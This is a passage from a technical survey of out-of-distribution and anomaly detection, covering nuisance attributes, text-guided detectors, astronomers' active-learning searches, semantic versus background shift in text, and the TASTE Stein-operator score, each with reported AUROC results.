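*Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning* (Gandrakota, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies nuisance-randomized distillation to jets, the sprays of particles that a collision produces. The attribute to ignore is a jet's mass, which physicists care about because an unknown particle could appear as a bump in the distribution of jet masses. Such a particle would be rare, so physicists first use an anomaly detector to filter out as many ordinary jets as they can, then look for a bump in the masses of the remaining jets.

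If the detector selects ordinary jets of a certain mass more often than others, it creates a bump in the mass distribution, and physicists may announce a particle that doesn't exist. The score therefore has to be independent of mass among jets of each known kind. Mass is a nuisance for the detector because a later step uses it to look for new particles.

Gandrakota and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two known kinds of jet apart, using simulated data with the mass divided into narrow bins. They used jets from top quarks as the unknown kind. Their baseline was a variational autoencoder trained on the most common kind of jet. To measure distortion, they compared the mass distribution of these common jets before and after keeping only the most anomalous half.

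| Detector | AUROC for top-quark jets | Distortion of the mass distribution (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.255 |
| Distilled classifier, largest raw output | 0.914 | 0.168 |
| Distilled classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.118 |

Both new detectors distort the mass less and detect slightly better. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing mass, because the classifier, unlike the autoencoder, also learned from labels and a second kind of jet. Some distortion remains, probably because a penalty discourages dependence on mass without forbidding it.

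### Instructions in plain language

Labelling a nuisance for every training image takes work, and both methods need the nuisance to vary within the training set. If every bird in training is on water, Red PANDA has only one group, and reweighting the images cannot add land backgrounds. A model that connects images with text can help here because its own training data already included many images of land.

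Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, use CLIP for this. CLIP places images and descriptions in one shared space, and the method, LAFT, looks for the directions in that space that correspond to an attribute:

1. The operator writes descriptions that differ in the attribute's value, such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" and the same with other hair colours.
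2. CLIP turns each description into a vector, and LAFT takes the difference between every pair of vectors.
3. Principal component analysis finds the main directions among these differences.
4. To guide the detector towards the attribute, LAFT keeps only the part of each image's features that lies along these directions. To ignore the attribute, it subtracts that part.
5. A nearest-neighbour detector scores the result.

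LAFT needs no training. These are the AUROCs for detecting an anomaly in one attribute when a second attribute also changes:

| Anomaly to detect | No instruction | Ignoring the second attribute | Guided to the relevant attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New digits, in changing colours | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.985 |
| Landbirds, on changing backgrounds | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.956 |

With coloured digits, ignoring colour works almost as well as attending to the digit, because little else varies. With birds, LAFT removes the background, reducing the AUROC for unfamiliar backgrounds from 0.680 to 0.527, but the AUROC for landbirds rises only from 0.823 without instructions to 0.848. Yun and colleagues explain that real photographs contain many more attributes than the two in the dataset. The toy model also predicts this. The 0.848 probably overstates the benefit, since it is the best of 14 settings for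 the number of directions removed, and most of the others scored within about 0.01 of 0.823. An operator without labelled anomalies would have to guess the setting.

Guiding requires some idea of what may go wrong, though not an exact one. When the descriptions named only waterbirds, the normal class, the AUROC for landbirds was still 0.943.

A person can also name an attribute to ignore for reasons of fairness. Yun and colleagues used LAFT to make a detector that compares celebrity photographs with descriptions ignore gender. The AUROC for gender fell from 0.994 to 0.500, while that for hair colour rose slightly, from 0.934 to 0.951.

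Many industrial detectors now also accept text instructions, but they don't necessarily follow them. In *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection*, Samele, Lomurno and colleagues (2026) told three such detectors to inspect one part of an object, such as the grey wire in a cable. They counted objects with defects in other parts as normal.

| Detector | Other images are free of defects | Some have defects in other parts |
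|---|---|---|
| AnomalyGPT | 0.903 | 0.663 |
| LogSAD | 0.976 | 0.730 |
| AA-CLIP | 0.791 | 0.647 |

All three detectors kept reacting to defects they had been told to ignore. In a separate test, AnomalyGPT's AUROC stayed at 0.974 when Samele and colleagues deleted the list of defects from its prompt, and dropped to 0.826 only when they also deleted the object's name. They conclude that text can point these detectors towards defects they would have found anyway, but can't make them ignore any.

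They attribute this to the design of the detectors, which never use the instruction in the final decision about an image. To fix this, they gave LogSAD a mask that hides everything except the named part. The drop between the two tests shrank from 0.246 to 0.085, which they count as a recovery. But the masked detector scored only 0.651 on the harder test, worse than without the mask, because the mask often hid the defect too. The mask did help when the instruction named three parts, raising the AUROC on that test from 0.918 to 0.950. LAFT, which was not in this comparison, changes the features before any scoring, so its instructions do affect the decision.

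Other work uses language to name the anomalies rather than the attributes to ignore. *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025) reports that, in surveillance video, prompts with specific actions such as "punching" work better than prompts about "abnormal" events. Specific prompts may suit a known list of crimes, but they again require someone to foresee what will go wrong. It is also unclear how much the meaning of a prompt contributes. *Do Words Matter?* (2026) points out that a new description changes both the meaning and the numerical position of its vector, so comparing prompts can't separate the two effects.

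### Nuisances that nobody listed or labelled

Every method so far depends on someone thinking of the nuisance. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves a related result, that a classifier can't become robust to a changing correlation between nuisance and label without knowledge beyond the training data.

This knowledge can be less exact than labels, however. Zhang and Ranganath replaced Waterbirds' background labels with the outer border of each image, assuming the bird is in the middle, and got comparable results. *Nuisances via Negativa* generalises the idea by damaging images until the object is unrecognisable, for example by shuffling patches, and treating whatever still predicts the label as a nuisance. The operator then has to know what makes an object recognisable instead of listing everything else. The damage must leave the nuisance intact, though. Shuffling patches can also destroy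 a nuisance that spans the whole image, such as a dog that often appears beside the cows, and the method then fails to remove that nuisance's influence.

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) targets correlations that no one has identified. This can help when an attribute is a nuisance because it correlates misleadingly with the classes. It can't determine whether night-time lighting should count as OOD, because the dog-breed app and the patrol robot have the same training photographs but only one of them should treat that lighting as OOD.

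Some attributes are also hard to put into words. LAFT slightly improved detection of defective products but didn't improve localisation of the defects within the image. Yun and colleagues suspect that LAFT removes subtle details that text doesn't capture well. For example, an inspector may recognise a bad weld at once but be unable to describe how it differs from a good one.

### Astronomers who judge one candidate at a time

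Experts can often recognise an interesting case even when they can't describe the relevant attributes. SNAD, a project that searches astronomical surveys for unusual objects, relies on this. In *SNAD*, Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) distinguish outliers, which an algorithm finds statistically unusual, from anomalies, which interest a scientist. The two often differ. In one of the project's early searches, 68% of the outliers were artefacts of problems such as faulty images or processing errors.

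What counts as an anomaly also depends on the expert and the goal. A supernova specialist may overlook an odd feature in the light of a Cepheid (a type of pulsating star) that a Cepheid specialist would notice immediately. Flares from small red stars are well known, but they counted as anomalies in a SNAD search meant to collect them.

SNAD therefore uses active learning. The algorithm shows an expert the objects it finds most unusual, the expert accepts or rejects them, and the algorithm adjusts its ranking to favour objects like the accepted ones. One search for supernovae started with about 26.5 million light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time. The experts looked at 2,100 outliers and found 104 objects resembling supernovae, including 57 that had not been reported before. Another search started with eight known superluminous supernovae, a rare and very bright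 type. Among 120 candidates, the experts found eight likely superluminous supernovae, two of them previously unreported.

A yield of 5% or 7% is impressive for such rare objects, but measuring what the feedback added would require running an ordinary outlier search on the same data. The approach also needs recorded data and an expert with time to look through it. Astronomers can inspect 2,100 light curves over weeks, but a self-driving car has to assess a scene immediately. The experts also judge only what the algorithm shows them, so they may never see an anomaly that starts far down the ranking.

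Its main advantage is that the experts can later change which attributes to ignore. Red PANDA builds the operator's decision into the encoder, so reversing it requires retraining. If the dog-breed company trained an encoder to ignore lighting and later sold it for the patrol robot, the robot's detector could do no better than chance at night, however well someone fitted the density. The risk is smaller in physics because each jet's mass is still recorded outside the OOD detector.

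The SNAD team first labelled artefacts without a specific scientific goal, then trained a classifier to recognise them and gave its output to the detector as an additional feature. This reduced the number of artefacts among the outliers without deleting any information about them. Later the team searched for artefacts instead, and collected 1,127 images of them for training other astronomers' software.

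## Text and photographs: which detector wins depends on the kind of shift

Most operators pick a ready-made detector rather than train an encoder to ignore chosen attributes. Picking a detector also means choosing which attributes to emphasize, because each kind of score responds to some attributes more than others. Arora, Huang and He (2021) tested how much this matters for English text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They found that a language model's likelihood was better at detecting a change of style or source, while a classifier's confidence was better at detecting new classes.

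### Reviews, news and two scores

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which help predict its label, and background features, which are equally common under every label. For a classifier of positive and negative film reviews, "best" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. Switching to book reviews replaces "movie" with "book" but leaves the words of praise much the same. This is a background shift, the textual counterpart of a covariate shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is an example of a semantic shift.

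They compared two scores. The first is the probability that a RoBERTa classifier, fine-tuned on the in-distribution texts, assigns to its top label. A low probability suggests that a text is out-of-distribution. The second is the perplexity of the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same texts. Perplexity depends on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), so a text doesn't get a high perplexity merely because it is long.

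Bayes' rule shows what the classifier's confidence leaves out. If background and semantic features are independent, then

p(y | x) ∝ p · p(semantic | y) · p(y)

The background has the same probability under every label y, so its factor cancels when the label probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore depends on a summary of the input that omits the background. The likelihood, p(background) · p(semantic), depends on both parts, so it can reveal either kind of shift. But ordinary variation in the background can hide a semantic shift, much as irrelevant attributes hid the anomaly in Reiss and colleagues' toy model.

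The table gives some of the AUROCs. The last column shows the change in the classifier's accuracy on the new texts, in percentage points. The last two rows use datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| In-distribution vs OOD | Shift | Confidence | Perplexity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories vs 36 others | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 | not applicable |
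| Four kinds of Wikipedia article vs ten others | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 | not applicable |
| Sentences from film reviews vs business reviews | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 | +0.6 |
| Full film reviews vs business reviews | Background | 0.671 | 0.779 | −0.1 |
| SNLI vs RTE | Background | 0.787 | 0.946 | −22.6 |
| MNLI vs RTE | Background | 0.765 | 0.680 | −8.3 |

Confidence detected OOD examples better than perplexity on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. Two semantic pairs are limited evidence, but controlled tests showed the same pattern. Moving more news categories out of the training set improved detection with confidence. Appending longer passages of unrelated text, from one source for in-distribution examples and another for OOD ones, improved detection with perplexity.

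The accuracy column suggests that confidence detects a change of source mainly when the change causes errors. Across the 12 background pairs, confidence had an AUROC of 0.756 to 0.859 on the five where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, and 0.451 to 0.671 on the other seven. The classifier trained on sentences from film reviews, for example, labelled 94.4% of business reviews correctly, so high confidence on them was justified. For harmless changes, Arora and colleagues suggest that it may be better to make the classifier work across sources than to detect the new one. An operator who has validated a system on only one source may still want to be warned when the source changes.

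### Fooling the language model with repetition

Both scores did badly on most of eight "challenge" sets built to expose weaknesses in language classifiers. In one set, the phrase "and true is true" appears five times at the end of a passage. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 on this set, so the altered passages usually scored as more normal than the originals. This happens because repeated words are easy to predict and lower the average. If the 20 words of a passage average 5 bits each and the 20 added words average 1 bit, the overall average falls to 3 bits. Perplexity did even worse (0.045) on sentence pairs that differ by one antonym, because the second sentence repeats nearly all of the first.

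Confidence scored between 0.516 and 0.637 on seven of the eight sets. These sets exploit shortcuts that worked during training, so the classifier is often confident and wrong. However, a simple word-count classifier trained on labelled examples of the altered texts scored at least 0.973 on every set but one, so the texts weren't especially hard to recognise.

The exception is a set of film reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion. Arora and colleagues count these as a semantic shift, although each edited review is still a film review with one of the same two labels. Someone who defines a semantic shift as the appearance of a new class would call them in-distribution.

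### What larger language models changed

RoBERTa and GPT-2 had about 110 million parameters each in these tests, so the exact figures are out of date. Even in 2021, a classifier three times larger closed most of the gap with perplexity on one background pair, perhaps because it had learned some background features, but it was no better at detecting new categories of news.

Changes of source have since become much easier to detect. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), which uses the same two kinds of shift, concludes that pretrained language models detect text from another domain almost perfectly. Its detector measures distances between a model's features, and had AUROCs of 0.990 to 1.000 with newsgroup posts as the in-distribution data. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested larger models. According to the summary in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, these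 models detect OOD text without fine-tuning and do better after fine-tuning on in-distribution text, and a simple score based on the angle between feature vectors works very well.

New classes within one domain remain harder. Zhang and colleagues, who divide a base model's likelihood by a fine-tuned model's, also compared this ratio with a detector that had learned from class labels. These are their AUROCs for unfamiliar requests to digital assistants, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for the first two scores:

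| Dataset | Known classes | Likelihood | Ratio | Detector trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 13 | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The detector with labels beats the plain likelihood on all three datasets, the same order as in 2021, although it uses Mahalanobis distance instead of confidence. The ratio closes the gap on the first two but not on CLINC150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels for 150 classes carry more useful information than labels for a few. A Llama 2 of nearly twice the size did no better on CLINC150 (0.915), so a better model of the text doesn't replace the information labels provide about which differences between requests matter.

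### ImageNet-OOD: new objects in the same kind of photograph

Most real changes mix the two kinds of shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tries to isolate semantic shift in photographs. Its 31,807 images show 637 classes that are not in ImageNet-1K but come from the larger ImageNet-21K. ImageNet's makers collected both sets in the same way, so a detector gets little help from differences in the source of the images.

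The benchmark's designers had to decide which classes count as new. They removed every class that contains a training class or falls within one, since an earlier benchmark had used "pastry dough" as OOD although "dough" is a training class. They also removed classes that people can't reliably tell from a training class, as with violas and violins. A classifier of dogs and vehicles could also be seen as a classifier of animals and vehicles, which would make a cat an unusual member of the first class. So they defined each training class as broadly as possible without merging it with another, and removed anything that fit the broader definition.

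They also excluded all living things, because WordNet, the tree of concepts behind ImageNet's labels, arranges them inconsistently. For instance, it doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore". This makes the benchmark cleaner, but it can't be used to test whether a detector for a cat-and-dog classifier would flag a fox.

The tests covered nine detectors and 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors. ASH-B alters a network's internal activations before computing a score. OpenImage-O also contains new objects, but its photographs come from a different source.

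| Detector | OpenImage-O vs ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD vs ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD vs sketches of familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top label | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

On OpenImage-O, ViM and ASH-B clearly improve on the top label's probability, a method from 2016, but on ImageNet-OOD none of the nine detectors beats it by more than about 0.01. In the last column, sketches count as in-distribution because they show familiar objects. All the AUROCs there are below 0.5, so the detectors tend to rate a sketch of a familiar object as more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of a new one. The newer detectors do this more than the 2016 method.

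Greater distance from the training data doesn't seem to fully explain why detectors respond more strongly to sketches. The designers sorted images from ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of familiar objects, by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph. At equal distances, ViM and two other recent detectors still responded more strongly to the renditions. The distances were measured using another encoder's features, so the comparison doesn't completely settle the question.

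Single images show the same sensitivity. ViM gave a photograph of an ostrich a lower out-of-distribution score than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. A zoomed-in version scored lower than only 61.6% of them, although the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. With randomly initialised networks, detectors rated blurred photographs as out-of-distribution and noisy ones as normal, while ImageNet-OOD images scored close to 0.5.

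### The same blurred photograph as an alarm and a false alarm

These results count against the newer detectors only if reacting to a sketch or a blurred photograph is a mistake. ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other damage, shows how much depends on that decision. In the new-class test of *ImageNet-OOD*, its images are in-distribution. In the same paper's failure test, they are OOD only if the classifier labels them wrongly. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count them all as OOD. If a detector flags each of the following photographs, the three tests grade it like this:

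| Flagged photograph | New-class test | Failure test | Test by Jaziri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog, labelled correctly | False alarm | False alarm | Correct alarm |
| Blurred dog, labelled wrongly | False alarm | Correct alarm | Correct alarm |
| Sharp dog, labelled wrongly | False alarm | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Sharp photograph of a new class | Correct alarm | Correct alarm | Correct alarm |

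The dog-breed app fits the first two tests fairly well, and the patrol robot fits the third. The choice of test affects which method looks best. In the failure test with sketches, the older method, the top label's probability, scores 0.768 and ViM scores 0.647. The older method wins all five of the paper's failure tests.

A benchmark that combines several OOD datasets also makes a decision about their proportions. The AUROC against a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts. Take film reviews as the in-distribution data, and let a share w of the OOD texts be business reviews and the rest be edited film reviews. From Arora and colleagues' figures,

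perplexity: 0.779w + 0.535(1 − w)

confidence: 0.671w + 0.637(1 − w)

Perplexity is the better detector if w is above about 0.49, and otherwise confidence is. Averaging over a benchmark's datasets therefore means guessing the unknown p_ood. The usual guess is that every dataset is equally likely, which few operators would assume about their own system.

### Reporting which kind of shift occurred

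A detector could report what kind of change it found and let each operator decide how to respond, so that nobody has to choose one definition in advance. If it reported blur, the dog-breed app would ignore it and the robot would slow down.

No single score can tell all out-distributions apart. Jaziri and colleagues extend Proposition 1, the result that every score fails to detect some out-distribution. They prove that two different out-distributions can both produce exactly the same distribution of scores as in-distribution data. In the two-dimensional Gaussian, for example, one could favour points whose coordinates have the same sign and the other points whose coordinates have opposite signs, without changing the distribution of distances from the origin.

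Their method, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, removes it with a diffusion model trained on in-distribution images, and takes several measures of how the image differs before and after denoising. These include squared pixel error, differences in another network's features, and changes in local structure, texture and frequency. On ImageNet, DISC repeats the measurements at ten noise levels and joins the results into one vector.

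A small network then learns from labelled examples to classify OOD images into five families. For ImageNet, the families are damaged photographs (ImageNet-C), two sets of difficult photographs, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, they are adversarially altered images, mirror images, images with a black patch, butterflies and digits. As a control, the same kind of network learns from the combined scores of ten ordinary detectors.

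| Accuracy at naming the family | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single ordinary detector | 0.235 | 0.529 |
| Ten ordinary detectors combined | 0.337 | 0.708 |
| DISC | 0.620 | 0.713 |

DISC does far better than the other methods on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 combining existing scores works almost as well. Each family is also a single dataset, so the network may partly be recognising how that dataset was processed. CIFAR-10 photographs, for instance, are 32 pixels wide, while the ImageNet experiments used images 64 pixels wide.

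Identifying the family of a shift is a different task from detecting the shift. As an ordinary detector, DISC had an AUROC of 0.989 for digits against ImageNet but only 0.557 for damaged photographs. On those photographs, one of its measures, the difference in another network's features, scored 0.606 alone, so the other measures seem to have obscured part of the signal.

The designer still has to choose the measures, list the families and collect examples of each. Jaziri and colleagues recommend choosing measures to suit the shifts that matter in the application, so the operator still has to solve part of the original problem. Without labelled examples, DISC can sort ImageNet's OOD images into five clusters, but its accuracy falls to 0.478 and someone still has to interpret each cluster.

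### Answering as precisely as the input allows

Another approach is to let the classifier answer "animal" for the cat that might be either a new class or an unusual animal. *Fine-Grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Linderman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) arranges the training classes in a tree taken from WordNet. At each branching point, the network assigns a probability to every branch. The probability of a node is the product of the branch probabilities on the path from the root to that node.

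Suppose a photograph shows an unfamiliar species of bird. The network assigns 0.99 to "animal", 0.97 to "bird" if it is an animal, and 0.45 to "robin" if it is a bird. Multiplying these along the path gives the three nodes probabilities of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier stops at "bird", which is correct and more useful than just flagging the image as OOD. If the photograph shows a car and the network assigns only 0.6 to "animal", the classifier stops at the root, which amounts to an OOD flag.

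Training encourages this caution. For a photograph of a dog, the network learns to choose the correct branch at each point on the path to "dog" and to give equal probabilities to the branches at every other point, such as those between kinds of ball. This resembles outlier exposure, except that the outliers are other training images.

Linderman and colleagues held out 17 classes from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For an unfamiliar object, the correct answer was the most specific node in the tree that still contained it. With a threshold high enough to rule out 95% of the wrong nodes for familiar images, the classifier correctly labeled 73% of the OOD images and 74% of the familiar ones. But 15 of the 17 held-out classes belonged to large branches missing from training, so the correct answer was usually a very general node.

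Caution lowers accuracy on familiar images. In a version with a separate threshold for each node, accuracy fell from 82.75% to 74.46%. The average number of steps in the tree between the answer and the truth hardly changed, from 0.4045 to 0.4005, because the classifier made some correct answers vaguer but also replaced some wrong answers with vaguer correct ones.

The designer has to choose the threshold and, more importantly, the tree. With all thousand ImageNet classes, one detection score had an AUROC of 0.742 with the full WordNet tree and 0.798 with a two-level tree. Linderman and colleagues call the tree "a critical design choice" that probably depends on the application. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand's *ProHOC* also assigns OOD images to the internal nodes of a tree, using several networks for different depths, but it too starts from a given tree.

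A tree of object types also has no branch for lighting or image quality. If a photograph of a beagle at night lowers the classifier's confidence, the classifier may output "dog", as it would for an unfamiliar breed in daylight, and the patrol robot's operator could not tell the two cases apart.

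## TASTE: taking the relevant attributes from the deployed model

Which attributes are relevant can also depend on the deployed model. If a breed classifier labels beagles equally well by day and by night, a detector could reasonably ignore changes in lighting. On this view, a change in the inputs matters only if the model's output is sensitive to the attribute that changed.

### Defining out-of-distribution by the model's errors

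The most direct way to take the relevant attributes from the deployed model is to count an input as OOD if the model gets it wrong, as failure detection does. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply this rule to both new classes and altered images, and show how much the resulting labels depend on the classifier. On artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, a standard ResNet-50 was right 36.2% of the time and CLIP's version of ResNet-50 was right 60.6% of the time, so a detector that rejected every rendition would discard more right answers than wrong ones from CLIP. On ordinary photographs collected later, the standard network did better (72.4% against 59.5%).

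*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known origin of each test image. When the OOD images showed new classes, this detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because classifiers also mislabel some in-distribution images. When the OOD images were brightened, blurred or pixelated, the detector also rejected many images that the classifier labeled correctly.

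These definitions specify which inputs to flag but not how to find them, since nobody knows the correct label of a new input when it arrives. Averly and Chao compared five scores and found that a simple one, the probability of the top label, was generally best at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar classes.

### A quantity that averages zero on familiar data

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, build a score from the deployed model and a model of the inputs. They treat the deployed model as a function f that turns an input into one number, such as the probability of the predicted class. From the model of the inputs they need only the gradient of log p, a vector that points towards more typical inputs. Diffusion models estimate this gradient directly. (Statisticians call it the score, which has nothing to do with a detector's score.) TASTE combines the two as

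L(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f measures how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. The Laplacian Δf, the sum of the output's second derivatives, measures how the output curves. The second term is large if making the input slightly more typical would change the output a lot.

The average of L(x) over in-distribution data is zero. With one input variable, multiplying L by p gives

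p·f″ + p′·f′ = (p·f′)′

because p times the derivative of log p is p′. The average of L is the integral of this expression, which is p·f′ at the far right minus p·f′ at the far left. Both are zero as long as p fades out faster than f′ grows. With more variables, integration by parts gives the same result.

The rule that turns f into L is called the Langevin Stein operator. A Stein operator turns functions into functions that average zero under p. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) explains that statisticians usually apply such an operator to a large set of functions and find the largest average on new data. If the set is rich enough, this detects any difference between the new data's distribution and p. Kozyra and Reinert instead apply the operator to a single function, the deployed model.

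### How the model's sensitivity selects the relevant shifts

Suppose the inputs now come from another distribution q. Integrating by parts again gives

average of L over q = −(average over q of ∇f · ∇log(q/p))

The vector ∇log(q/p) points in the direction in which inputs have become relatively more common. If the model's output doesn't change in that direction, the product is zero and the shift has no effect on the average.

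For example, let p be the standard Gaussian in the plane and f(x) = x₁. Then ∇log p = −x, ∇f = (1, 0) and the Laplacian of f is zero, so L(x) = −x₁. Moving the mean of the inputs by m along x₁ changes the average of L from 0 to −m, while moving it by m along x₂ leaves the average at 0. Both shifts raise the average of −log p by m²/2, so the likelihood can't be used to tell them apart. The model f depends only on x₁, so x₁ is the relevant attribute and x₂ is a nuisance, without anyone having to list attributes.

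The Laplacian matters when the output is a curved function of the input. For example, if f(x) = x₁²/2, the gradient term is −x₁², which averages −1 on in-distribution data. The Laplacian adds 1 and restores the average to zero.

The identity concerns averages, and single inputs are much noisier. In the first example with m = 1, flagging low values of −x₁ has an AUROC of 0.76, but the same rule would have an AUROC of 0.24 if the inputs moved the other way. Flagging large values of either sign gives 0.64 whichever way the inputs move. Over a batch of 100 inputs, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a shift of 1 is obvious.

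### Harmful and harmless shifts

Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on points from the standard Gaussian to predict x₂ − x₁, then moved the test points a distance of 10 in various directions. The prediction error and the average of L were both largest in magnitude when the points moved along (1, −1), the direction in which the target changes fastest. Moving them along (1, 1), which leaves the target unchanged, had little effect on either. The likelihood was nearly the same in every direction.

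L agrees with the error here because the network learned the rule only near its training points. A model that computed x₂ − x₁ exactly would make no errors anywhere, but L would still average 14.1 after a move of 10 along (1, −1). So TASTE measures how far the inputs have moved in directions the model responds to, whether or not the model's outputs are correct.

The second test used handwritten digits on a larger black background. Shifting the digits horizontally or vertically left the classifier's accuracy and the average L almost unchanged. Rotating them lowered the accuracy and raised the average L. Likelihood-based scores did not distinguish shifts from rotations.

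The results on photographs are less clear. Kozyra and Reinert combined a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10 with an existing diffusion model of the same images, and scored each image separately. The table gives average AUROCs. The last column is for a score based only on the length of ∇log p, without the classifier.

| OOD inputs | Probability of the top label | Energy | TASTE | Length of ∇log p alone |
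|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images (altered to fool the classifier) | 0.358 | 0.355 | 0.614 | 0.534 |
| Corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.612 | 0.626 | 0.619 | 0.636 |
| Rotated, shifted or otherwise perturbed photographs (CIFAR-10-P) | 0.598 | 0.611 | 0.595 | 0.579 |
| Five other datasets, including SVHN | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.765 | 0.445 |

TASTE had the best overall average of the seven detectors compared, 0.629 against 0.608 for the next best, mainly because the others did badly on adversarial images. Under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, TASTE's AUROC rose from 0.479 to 0.861 as the permitted change per colour value grew from 2 to 8 levels out of 255, but it was only 0.495 under a simpler attack with the same 8-level limit. On the other datasets, TASTE had the lowest AUROC of the three established scores in the table but the best FPR95.

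Using the classifier's sensitivity clearly helps with unfamiliar datasets, where the length of ∇log p alone does worse than chance. It doesn't help with corrupted photographs. This is roughly what one would expect if the classifier tolerates some of the corruption, but in that case AUROC is the wrong measure of success, because the benchmark counts corrupted photographs as OOD even when the classifier labels them correctly. Grading by the classifier's errors, as Averly and Chao do, would test TASTE's purpose more directly.

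The Laplacian contributed little on CIFAR-10, where dropping it lowered the overall AUROC from 0.630 to 0.625, but better estimates of it improved the results on rotated digits. Kozyra and Reinert left the Laplacian out on ImageNet, where computing it takes too long. In one ImageNet test, TASTE had an average AUROC of 0.745 over five OOD datasets, ranging from 0.948 on house numbers to 0.593 on pictures of places.

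### Maps of where the change is

L(x) is a sum with one term for each colour value i in the image:

Lᵢ(x) = ∂²f/∂xᵢ² + (∂log p/∂xᵢ) · (∂f/∂xᵢ)

Each term also averages zero on in-distribution data. Adding the terms for each pixel's three colour channels gives a map of which parts of the image contribute to the alarm.

Kozyra and Reinert tested these maps on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products with the defects marked. The AUROC for telling defective pixels from normal ones averaged 0.698. It was 0.868 for textured materials, such as leather or carpet, and 0.612 for objects, whose defects include missing parts.

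The modest result is unsurprising, since neither the classifier nor the diffusion model was trained on these products. The classifier was trained to name ImageNet objects, so the features it is sensitive to may have little to do with whether a product is faulty. The diffusion model is also an odd choice. The paper says it was trained on ImageNet, but the name of the published model refers to celebrity faces. These maps therefore test whether the method can find visual irregularities using models trained for other purposes. They are weak evidence about a deployed inspection system, whose classifier would be trained to recognize defects.

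### Errors in the estimated gradient

An operator has only an estimate of ∇log p, so the average of L on in-distribution data may not be exactly zero. Kozyra and Reinert correct for this by measuring the average on held-out training data and subtracting it. In the example with f(x) = x₁, suppose the estimate is −x + (0.3, 0) instead of −x. Every value of L is then too high by 0.3, and the subtraction removes the error. If the estimate is −0.9x, a shift of m along x₁ changes the average by −0.9m instead of −m, which is slightly too small but has the correct sign.

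In general, the correction guarantees an average of zero when nothing has shifted, however bad the estimate is. Under a shift, the remaining error is at most the product of three factors:

- the root-mean-square error of the estimated gradient on in-distribution data
- the typical size of ∇f
- the typical size of q/p − 1, which measures how far q is from p

The last two factors are fourth roots of average fourth powers, so rare large values count heavily. For a Gaussian whose mean moves by 1, the third factor is about 4. When the mean moves by 10, as in the two-dimensional experiment, the factor is about 10⁶⁵, though that experiment used the exact gradient and so didn't need the bound. The bound is therefore informative only for mild shifts. It does not apply to inputs that are impossible under p, as house numbers may be under the CIFAR-10 distribution. For those, TASTE relies on the diffusion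 model's gradient in a region where the model had no training data.

A worse estimate reduced detection performance only moderately on ImageNet. When Kozyra and Reinert shrank the images and used a lower-resolution diffusion model, the average AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.690, and the detector ran about four times faster.

### Changes in proportion

Even a perfect gradient can miss a shift that changes only the proportions of well-separated clusters of inputs, such as dogs and trucks. In that case, q/p is constant within each cluster, so ∇log(q/p) is zero nearly everywhere inputs occur. By the identity above, the average of L stays near zero for practically any model f.

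This can hide a large loss of accuracy. If a classifier is right on 99% of dogs and 60% of trucks, and trucks go from 10% of the inputs to 90%, its accuracy falls from 95.1% to 63.9%. TASTE's average would barely move. Counting the predicted labels would reveal the change.

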